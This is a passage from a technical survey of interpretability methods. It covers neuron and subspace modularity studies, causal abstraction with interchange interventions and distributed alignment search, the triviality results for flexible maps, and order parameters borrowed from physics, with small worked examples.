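Masks can also show whether a network reuses its parts. If it does, the masks for two tasks that both require addition should keep many of the same weights. Csordás and colleagues report that common networks fail to reuse parts. A network may therefore have several copies of the same function for different contexts, which a definition that requires one part per function would miss.

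### Neurons that are active together

Another approach is to cluster neurons by their activity. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) uses a graph in which the strength of each edge is the similarity between the two neurons it connects. It scores a grouping by $Q$, the share of edge strength inside groups minus the share expected if connections were random but each neuron kept the same total edge strength. In the six-neuron example, 16 of the 20 units of edge strength lie inside the two groups, a share of 0.8. The expected share is 0.5, so $Q$ is 0.3.

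Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group neurons and input texts at the same time. They recorded how active each MLP neuron was on each text in three Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. A module in their sense is a set of neurons $U_k$ paired with a set of texts $S_k$. They look for the $K$ pairs that maximise

$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \cdot B, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

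where $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module. The second factor, $B$, penalises very small modules.

In a small example, two neurons are active mainly on two mathematical texts and two others mainly on two stories. Each neuron's activation is 1.5 on its own kind of text and 0.4 on the other. Grouping each pair of neurons with its own kind of text gives $\xi = 1.5$ and $B = 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4$, so the score is 6. Moving one story and one story neuron into the mathematical module lowers $\xi$ to 1.06, $B$ to 1.8 and the score to about 1.9.

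The algorithm starts from a rough clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module where it raises the score most, then does the same with the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. In the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, this gave a score of 25.2, compared with 16.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. The comparison has limited value because the standard methods do not optimise this score.

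A better test used the modules' average activations to predict the category of a new text. With ten modules, a simple classifier was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for clusters from the best standard method. With other numbers of modules, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 5.9 percentage points. The modules contain information about a text's category, but not much more than ordinary clusters do.

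Yu and colleagues' method assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so the modules they call decoupled cannot overlap. Their chart shows that each module is most active on its own texts, which is the pattern the algorithm searches for. Running the same search on shuffled activations would show how much of the pattern comes from the search.

The researcher also chooses the number of modules, $K$. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for algorithmic programming at $K = 10$ was replaced at $K = 20$ by narrower modules, including one for debugging and one for systems software. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. The pattern resembles the splitting of SAE latents in larger dictionaries, and it does not settle whether any one value of $K$ is right.

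None of these tests changes a module to see what happens. Neurons that are active together on mathematical texts might do calculations, or they might only respond to digits and symbols and have little effect on the answer.

### Neurons that several tasks share

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) define modules by causal effect. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists have linked each domain to a different network in the human brain, although many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner.

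Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different correct answers. In one social task, a person has just won or lost a competition, and the model must say how he feels. In a physical task, light falls on rough charcoal or a shiny knife, and the model must say whether the surface absorbs or reflects it. Han and colleagues used gradient attribution to estimate each hidden MLP neuron's effect on the answer, then took the top 0.1% for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

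The average Jaccard index between these sets was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. For sets of 1,000 neurons, that is about 229 and 58 shared neurons respectively. Even tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons. Tasks in different domains still share far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05%.

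Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, and the clusters largely matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.78. They had fixed the number of clusters at four, so the result is stronger evidence for the boundaries between the domains than for the number of domains. The pattern of overlap was similar in all six models.

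They then ablated the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another. The next table gives the average results for each domain. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell when they ablated neurons from that domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
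| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

For the first three domains, this is a double dissociation: ablating either the language neurons or the reasoning neurons hardly affects the other ability. The difference for social reasoning is in the same direction but is not statistically significant.

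The size of the losses depends on the type of ablation. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. They also tried mean ablation in one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, and the losses within a domain fell to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, 1.9 for social reasoning and 1.8 for physical reasoning, compared with about 0.6 points on tasks in other domains. The losses were still larger within a domain than outside it, but the model kept most of its ability without what these neurons contribute on a given input. The top neurons are therefore only part of what supports each domain.

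The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. The models have some specialised neurons at the top of the ranking and many shared ones below.

### Controls for similar prompts

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so neurons that respond to vocabulary could produce the same clusters. Han and colleagues repeated the clustering with four measures of how similar the prompts are, in place of neuron overlap:

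| Basis for clustering the tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| The input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 |

They also used regression to test whether sharing a domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with every measure of similarity, although the effect was weakest with sentence embeddings, which capture the most meaning. Similar wording therefore explains at most part of the pattern.

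As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small. It answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks but only 3% to 9% on reasoning tasks, where chance is 25%. The overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57. They conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the tasks.

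GPT-2 is a weaker control than it seems. It scored below chance because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. A model that hardly distinguishes two prompts will have few neurons that respond to the difference, so its overlap would be low regardless of what causes the low overlap in larger models.

The type of answer could also be a confound. Han and colleagues measured each neuron at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. Arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers and emotion tasks have words for feelings, so neurons that promote certain kinds of word could account for some of the overlap. The similarity tests compare prompts, so they do not address this. Comparing tasks that need the same reasoning but have different kinds of answers would help to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answers.

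### Modules as subspaces

If neurons have mixed roles, as they do when a network stores features in superposition, two functions might share all their neurons and still be separable. Saha and colleagues therefore look for modules among directions in activation space. They multiply an activation vector $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

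The first block should contain what function A needs and the second what function B needs. The residual block $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. To ablate a function, they set its block to zero and convert the vector back with $Q^{-1}$.

The matrix can be one of three kinds. A permutation matrix only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole neurons. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, which preserves lengths and angles. An invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit. The tests are nested because every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible. The strictest kind of matrix that succeeds indicates how the network arranges the two functions.

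Suppose function A needs a number $a$, function B needs a number $b$, and the network stores both in two units:

| Activations of the two units | Strictest map that separates $a$ from $b$ |
|---|---|
| $(a,\; b)$ | Permutation |
| $\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$ | Orthogonal |
| $(a + 0.8b,\; 0.6b)$ | Invertible |

In the second row, each unit mixes both numbers equally, but rotating by 45 degrees recovers them. In the third row, $a$ lies along the direction (1, 0) and $b$ along (0.8, 0.6). These directions are not perpendicular, so projecting out the direction for $b$ also shortens the part for $a$ to 60% of its length. Using an invertible map to separate the two numbers first lets us set $b$ to zero and leave exactly $(a, 0)$.

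To score a separation, Saha and colleagues use the double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\big)$$

The selective drop $s_i$ is the accuracy lost on task $i$ when its own subspace is missing, and the collateral drop $c_i$ is the accuracy lost when the other task's subspace is missing. The index uses the smaller selective drop and the larger collateral drop, so a strong effect on one task cannot make up for a weak effect on the other.

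One of their experiments used recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry their activations forward. The networks saw noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal told them which of the two to report. These are the average accuracies over ten networks with an invertible map:

| Ablation | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
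| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The selective drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. That is high for this task, where the index could hardly exceed 0.37. The network has only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and an ablation that reduced the network to guessing would lower accuracy by about 37 points. Comparing the index across tasks can be misleading unless the tasks have similar limits.

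The last row shows that both tasks also depend on the residual, so the motion and colour subspaces are separable from each other but not from the rest of the network.

### Networks that seem to lack modules

The main experiment used recurrent networks with 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues looked at two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus function, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

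In 2019, Yang and colleagues had found that softplus networks form groups of specialised units and tanh networks do not. Saha and colleagues saw the same difference. They classed 74% of units in the softplus networks as specialised for one of the two tasks, based on how much each unit's activity varied during each task, but only 30% in the tanh networks. The double dissociation index adds to this picture:

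| Basis for separating the tasks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, ranked by variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two tasks are separable in both kinds of network, but in tanh networks they separate only into subspaces, not into groups of whole units. A search for a better assignment of whole units to tasks raised the index for tanh only to 0.08. In softplus networks, the invertible map did slightly worse than the orthogonal one. Orthogonal maps are a special case of invertible maps, so the best invertible map cannot be worse, and the search must have failed to find it. A low index can therefore result from a failed search even when the network has modules.

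In the networks that reported motion or colour, only invertible maps, which are more flexible than orthogonal maps, separated the tasks. Whole units and orthogonal maps failed to separate them, whatever the size of the subspaces.

These networks also show why researchers need ablation to test whether a network depends on the information they find in its activity. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction in the activity that best predicted the motion evidence, and another for colour. These directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

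### Retrieval instead of ablation

The evidence for image and language models comes from retrieval experiments. Only the experiments on recurrent networks measure how removing a subspace affects performance on a task. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes content and style, and syntax and meaning, as dissociating under ablation. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that testing behaviour in the image and language models is a next step.

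For images, they trained a map so that pictures of the same scene in different styles had similar vectors in the content block, and pictures of different scenes in the same style had similar vectors in the style block. They then found each new image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In the Swin-Base model, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. The ratio was 7.2 for an orthogonal map and 1.1 for a permutation. Most other image models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family none of the maps separated style well.

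Saha and colleagues did the same with sentences that share either grammar or meaning. In GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, orthogonal and invertible maps separated the two properties much better than permutations did.

Retrieval shows that a linear map can separate two kinds of information. If researchers can read two independent properties from different directions, they can usually find an invertible map that puts those directions in separate blocks. Such a map can exist even if the model never uses the properties separately. For these models, the results support a claim about how the information is arranged, but not yet a claim that the models have modules that do different jobs.

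### Maps that find what they were trained to find

Saha and colleagues train their maps to separate two functions, so a sufficiently flexible map might produce a separation that the network does not have. They tested this in the ten networks for motion and colour:

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Learned from the true answers | 0.261 |
| Learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| Random, with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |

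Flexibility alone therefore does not produce a double dissociation. In the networks with 11 tasks, Saha and colleagues also tried to separate comparing two stimuli from comparing them after a delay. The method should fail here, because the delayed task requires the same comparison plus memory, and it did. The highest index at any setting was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks.

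Saha and colleagues ran two similar controls on the image model. When they shuffled the labels for content and style, retrieval in Swin-Base fell to about chance. They also tried to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category. As expected, the method could not separate them, because the content determines the category.

These controls make it unlikely that the maps create a separation that the network lacks, but two concerns remain. While training the maps for recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues repeatedly estimated how much each ablation damaged its own task, and kept the version of the maps with the largest effects. They measured the final index on new trials, so chance effects should not inflate it much. Still, the index describes the best separation they found, and other maps might divide the same network differently.

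The other concern is how much a map may distort the space. Some invertible maps for the image model stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so a block could depend on activity differences that are tiny in the original network. Saha and colleagues found good separation across a wide range of distortion, which suggests the result does not depend on extreme maps. How strictly to limit such maps is also a problem for causal abstraction.

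### Modules of neurons and modules of directions

Han and colleagues found separate sets of neurons for language and reasoning, while Saha and colleagues could not separate syntax from meaning using whole units. These results are compatible, partly because the studies compared different functions. Han and colleagues count both syntax and word meaning as language, so a model could have separate neurons for language and reasoning but not for syntax and word meaning.

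The two studies also use different units. Han and colleagues ablated hidden MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis. Saha and colleagues used the activation vectors that one layer passes to the next, averaged over all tokens. In a transformer these vectors come from the residual stream, where the architecture provides no such basis, so a permutation would probably fail there even if the model had highly specialised hidden neurons. The failure in tanh networks is more informative because each of their units passes through its own nonlinear function.

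Researchers could settle much of this by applying the three kinds of map to the hidden neurons of one language model and measuring how ablation affects its performance on several tasks. If permutations did as well as invertible maps, a list of neurons would be enough to describe each module. If only the more flexible maps worked, describing a module would also require the map that defines its directions.

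## Checking that a high-level description matches the network

To explain a behaviour, a researcher who has divided a network into features or modules must also propose an algorithm, specifying what each part computes and how the results combine. Many algorithms can produce the same outputs, so correct outputs do not show which one the network uses. Causal abstraction provides a stricter test. The researcher changes a step in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the two still give the same result.

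### Two models and the maps between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model has variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are its activations, and its weights and nonlinear functions supply the mechanisms. The algorithm's variables are its inputs, intermediate results and output. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value.

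Let $L$ be the network, or low-level model, and $H$ the algorithm, or high-level model. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Here $L_i$ is the network with the intervention in place, and Solve gives the values of all variables after the model has run. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Floridi's consistency condition compares only the states that two descriptions permit, while this equation has to hold again after every intervention.

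*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation does not specify where in the network each variable of the algorithm is. An alignment adds this information by assigning each high-level variable a group of low-level variables and a function that converts the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. The groups cannot overlap, and the alignment ignores any low-level variables left over. If the maps built from an alignment satisfy the equation, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

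### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that it first computes $P = x + y$, then adds $z$, and that a certain group of neurons holds $P$. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the base run, she replaces the group's activations with those from the source run and lets the network finish. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching, but here the researcher uses the hypothesized algorithm to predict the output. $P$ is 9 on the source input and $z$ is 3 on the base input, so the output should be 12.

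An output of 12 would not settle the matter. Suppose a rival hypothesis is that the neurons hold $y + z$, which is 11 on the source input. Adding the base value of $x$, which is 1, also gives 12. A different source input separates the two hypotheses:

| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 12 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 13 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 16 |
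| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The first two hypotheses make different predictions only if $x$ and $z$ change by different amounts between the base and the source. With the first source input, both rise by 3.

Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the neurons hold $x + y$ and all digits are equally likely, the correct hypothesis has an IIA of 100%. The rival hypothesis scores only 6.7%, although both predict every ordinary sum correctly. But the rival would also score 100% if the researcher chose only pairs in which all three digits rise by the same amount. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher chose the pairs and how well other hypotheses do on them.

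### The equality task

Much of this research uses a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The obvious algorithm computes one variable for each pair, "same" or "different", and then compares the two variables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that implements this algorithm. When the objects are zeros and ones, two neurons in its first hidden layer compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and two more do the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. If $d_1$ is the sum of the first two activations and $d_2$ the sum of the other two, the rest of the network computes

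$$\text{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,d_1 - 0.99\,d_2\big)$$

The answer is yes if the result is 0. With (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source, the answer to each is no, because exactly one pair matches. The second pair matches in the source, so we replace the base activations for that pair with those from the source. Both $d_1$ and $d_2$ are then 0, and the network answers yes. The algorithm also gives yes, because it now has "same" for both pairs.

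To get from this network to the algorithm, the researcher drops variables by ignoring the second hidden layer, merges variables by treating the two neurons for each pair as one, and merges values by treating the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same value, "different". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of these three operations. Recording only whether a neuron fires is another example of merging values.

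They also built a larger network by hand for three kinds of object, with 81 possible inputs. Swapping one of the two intermediate variables gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both from separate sources gives 531,441. They report that the algorithm and the network agree on every combination. Researchers can't check a language model this completely, so they have to rely on samples.

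### Distributed alignment search

An alignment made of whole neurons fails if the network spreads a variable over several neurons that also hold other information. For example, suppose the adding network stores $P = x + y$ and $z$ in two neurons as

$$u_1 = 0.8P - 0.6z, \qquad u_2 = 0.6P + 0.8z$$

The rest of the network adds $P$ and $z$ correctly by computing $0.2u_1 + 1.4u_2$. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping a single neuron never gives the predicted 12:

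| What the researcher swaps | Output |
|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 6.6 |
| $u_2$ | 14.4 |
| $0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2$, which equals $P$ | 12 |

For the last row, she rotates the activations to coordinates in which $P$ and $z$ are separate, swaps $P$, and rotates back.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher proposes an algorithm, chooses a layer, and decides how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables gets. In each training step, DAS runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates both activation vectors, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, reverses the rotation, and finishes the base run. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the output matches the algorithm's prediction, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on held-out pairs.

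A probe is a model trained to predict a variable from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. DAS tests the effect on the output, but it doesn't separately check that the swapped coordinates hold the right value. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers take a good match between outputs as sufficient evidence for the whole alignment.

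### Other methods in the same terms

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that most methods of mechanistic interpretability test some high-level model, even if researchers don't state it:

| Method | High-level model | What an exact match means |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching to find a mediator | A chain from input to patched part to output | The input affects the output only through that part |
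| Ablation to erase a concept | Input, output and a switch for the ablation | Ablation causes the expected errors and no others |
| Circuit analysis | Input, output and a switch that cuts all connections outside the circuit | The behaviour survives when the switch is on |
| SAE | The original network with latents in place of one layer's activations | The latents preserve everything the network computes at that layer |

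Path patching also fits. It nests interchange interventions, since the researcher inserts a value from a run that she has already altered.

Some of these tests establish little about how a network computes its output. In circuit analysis, the high-level model has no variables for intermediate results, so a circuit that preserves the behaviour can pass whatever algorithm it uses. Testing the claim that some heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on the position of the repeated name requires a high-level model with a variable for that position, and swaps that change the variable's value. Ablation can likewise show that a network uses a concept, but not how it uses it.

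An SAE's encoder and decoder would translate the network exactly only if they reconstructed every activation perfectly, which they never do in practice. Even then, someone would still have to work out which latents correspond to which variables in an algorithm.

### Approximate matches

Exact matches are rare in trained networks, so researchers need to measure how close a match is. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a general score that leaves three choices open: how to compare a network state with an algorithm state, how often each intervention occurs, and how to summarise the results. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the average score across swaps, where each swap scores 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

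These choices can affect whether someone accepts the algorithm. Suppose the adding network stores $x + y$ correctly up to 15 but records any larger sum as 15. With random digits, this affects 6% of source inputs, so the IIA is 94%. The average error is only 0.1, while the largest is 3. Someone who wants a rough account of the network could accept the algorithm based on its IIA and average error, but these would not be enough for someone who needs to rely on every answer. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of score to the situation, and suggest that safety may require a perfect match on some kinds of input.

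### Matching any algorithm to any network

The definitions so far allow any invertible map between network and algorithm. Philosophers allowed similar freedom decades ago. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping makes the system's states follow the computation's steps. A series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this was too permissive. Later accounts required the system's parts to have the right causal relations, a requirement that causal abstraction makes precise.

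That requirement does not remove the problem, because a map can do part of the computation itself. Consider a system for hierarchical equality with two hidden variables. One records whether the first pair matches, and the other holds the final answer, which the output copies. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but the map can compute this from the other two, since the second pair matches exactly when the answer is yes and the first pair matches, or the answer is no and the first pair doesn't. To "set" the missing variable, the map computes the answer that would follow and writes it into the system. Under this map, the system matches the two-step algorithm exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard use this system and the algorithm as an example of translating between sets of variables.

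Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove a far more general result. Given five assumptions, some map aligns any algorithm for a task with any network that does the task:

| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True of text and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different states in every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding |
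| From every layer, some state leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| The network gives the right answers | Usual for networks that researchers study |

Suppose that the researcher wants to align a layer of the adding network with the rival variable $y + z$, and that every input produces a different state in that layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then compute $y + z$ from the state and write it into one coordinate. When she swaps that coordinate, the result is usually a combination that no input produces. The map can assign this combination to any unused network state, including one that leads to the output the rival predicts.

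The second assumption is needed here because, if the layer held only $x + y$ and $z$, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would produce the same state, and no map could recover $y + z$, which is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. The fifth is needed because, without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and leave the network's answer unchanged.

The theorem shows only that a map exists, and the map might be impossible to learn. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained and compared three kinds of map: one that uses whole neurons, one that rotates the activations as in DAS, and a nonlinear one made of an invertible neural network. These extend the nested families of maps used to separate modules.

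The first experiment used small three-layer MLPs trained on hierarchical equality, which they learned almost perfectly. With rotations, IIA for the two-step algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work with DAS, but with nonlinear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. Whether the third layer appears to represent the two comparisons separately therefore depends on which maps the researcher allows. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

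The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models had learned the task. Nonlinear maps still reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

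Perfect IIA can therefore occur even when the network cannot do the task, which is a stronger result than the theorem's. Networks that have learned a task present a milder version of the same problem. In intervention-based tests, even the tiny XOR networks described earlier matched their candidate algorithms in many ways. Sun and Toneva so treat a successful alignment as necessary for an interpretation, but not as proof that the network implements the algorithm.

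### Complexity and new inputs

One response to this result is to penalize complex maps. In the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map worked from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The complexity needed for a good match therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, even when the best possible score does not.

It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. If a rotation reaches 85% and an eight-layer map reaches 99%, the theory doesn't determine which result to believe. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, which arose because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network itself does not represent. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels or how many bits are needed to describe it,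 but never agreed on one. Reporting IIA for maps of several sizes, on both the trained network and a random copy, at least lets readers see the trade-off.

Another response is to test the map on new kinds of input. The Pythia maps worked on new sentences, but those sentences used the same names as the training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. A map that recognises inputs and looks up the desired answer would fail this test, so it is much more informative than testing on an ordinary held-out sample. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to admit.

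Failure on new names is harder to interpret than success. The map may have memorised its training data, or it may locate a real variable, but only for names in that data. Training on more names could help distinguish these explanations.

### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, and in the largest Pythia model the IIA of rotations followed the model's progress on the task much more closely. But this restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly, and researchers want to find out whether they do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry that the restriction is too strict, and cite small recurrent networks that appear to store sequences in a nonlinear form. The IIA of rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even rotations can learn part of the task.

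Researchers were already disagreeing about linear maps. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping the activations within a subspace can change the output through a normally inactive pathway, and called the result an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that an intervention may legitimately use directions that the rest of the network ignores.

The adding network supports the reply. Suppose one neuron holds $P$, another holds $z$, and the output is their sum. Raising $P$ by 1 and lowering $z$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so this is an ignored direction. Changing $P$ alone moves the activations partly along that direction, yet $P$ is clearly a real variable. Using an ignored direction is therefore not enough to show that a variable is spurious.

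In the newest objection, which is harder to answer, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and another that changes the output. Their thought experiment adds a neuron to an English language model that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it affects nothing. They then consider the false hypothesis that gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can pick out a direction halfway between the useless neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping activations along that direction turns a difference in gender into a change in the verb, so "The man next to the counter" might continue with "are".

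Checking ordinary outputs would expose this case, since the model correctly continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". The same problem can arise, however, with a hypothesis that predicts every ordinary output correctly. Give the adding network one neuron for $P = x + y$, one for $z$, and a third that stores $x$ but does not affect the output. The rival variable is now a linear combination of the three:

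$$y + z = P + z - x$$

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, the map sets $y + z$ to its source value of 12 and keeps the base values $x = 1$ and $z = 3$. To make the equation hold, it must set $P$ to 10, so the network outputs 10 + 3 = 13, as the rival hypothesis predicts. This works for every pair of inputs, so both hypotheses have an IIA of 100%, although the network never uses $y + z$. Testing on new inputs would not reveal the error, and the map is already as simple as a linear map can reasonably be.

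This map has to stretch the space, so it is not a rotation. But limiting DAS to rotations may offer little protection. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that, in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found parasite features in pretrained models using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They argue that rotations are not safe either.

In the adding network, a researcher could rule out the rival hypothesis about $y + z$ by fixing the third neuron at its average value before looking for a map. The network would still add correctly and the hypothesis about $x + y$ would still pass the test, but no map could recover $y + z$ from the two remaining neurons. This check is harder in a language model, because directions there are rarely as inactive as that neuron and removing one may change other behaviour. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it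 is difficult even to define when two directions in a deep network operate independently.

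## Measurements of the network as a whole

To test an algorithm by causal abstraction, a researcher has to propose its variables and find each of them in the network. Physicists can often describe a system without such detail. For example, they can measure the temperature of a gas without following any molecule. Similarly, if 700 of a magnet's 1,000 atoms point up and 300 point down, its magnetisation is 400, whichever atoms they are. This number predicts how strongly the magnet pulls on iron. It also depends on how the atoms are organised, because above a certain temperature they no longer favour a common direction and the magnetisation drops to zero.

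A counterpart for neural networks should likewise predict behaviour and change when the internal organisation changes. Neither the loss nor the sum of the squared weights is suitable. The loss, a network's average prediction error, measures behaviour, but networks with different algorithms can have the same loss. Rescaling a neuron's weights can change the sum of the squared weights without changing what the network computes, a drawback shared by the n-cut.

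Physicists call a quantity like magnetisation an order parameter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines one for networks as a single number that is small in one regime and large in another, and adds that it is most convincing when it is not the metric that researchers want to explain. Accuracy on new data is therefore a poor order parameter for the point at which a network stops memorising and learns a rule. A sudden jump does not prove a phase transition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that true phase transitions exist only in the limit of infinitely large systems and that finite systems usually change smoothly, so researchers would have to show that the jump becomes sharper in larger networks.

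*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) applies this approach to a network with two hidden layers. Depending on the training settings, the network learns well, fails to learn, or fluctuates too much to learn. These phases show whether training succeeded, but interpretability researchers usually want to distinguish networks that have learned the same task in different ways.

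An average can also miss organisation. In a spin glass, a disordered magnetic material, each atom freezes in its own direction, so the average magnetisation is about zero. It is also about zero in a hot magnet, where the atoms keep flipping. Physicists needed a new order parameter to tell the two apart. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) raises the possibility that neural networks also need new order parameters, and that another neural network may be needed to find them.

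### The local learning coefficient

One candidate measurement of the whole network comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers who apply the theory to neural networks aim to understand training as a series of phase transitions that depend on the geometry of the loss.

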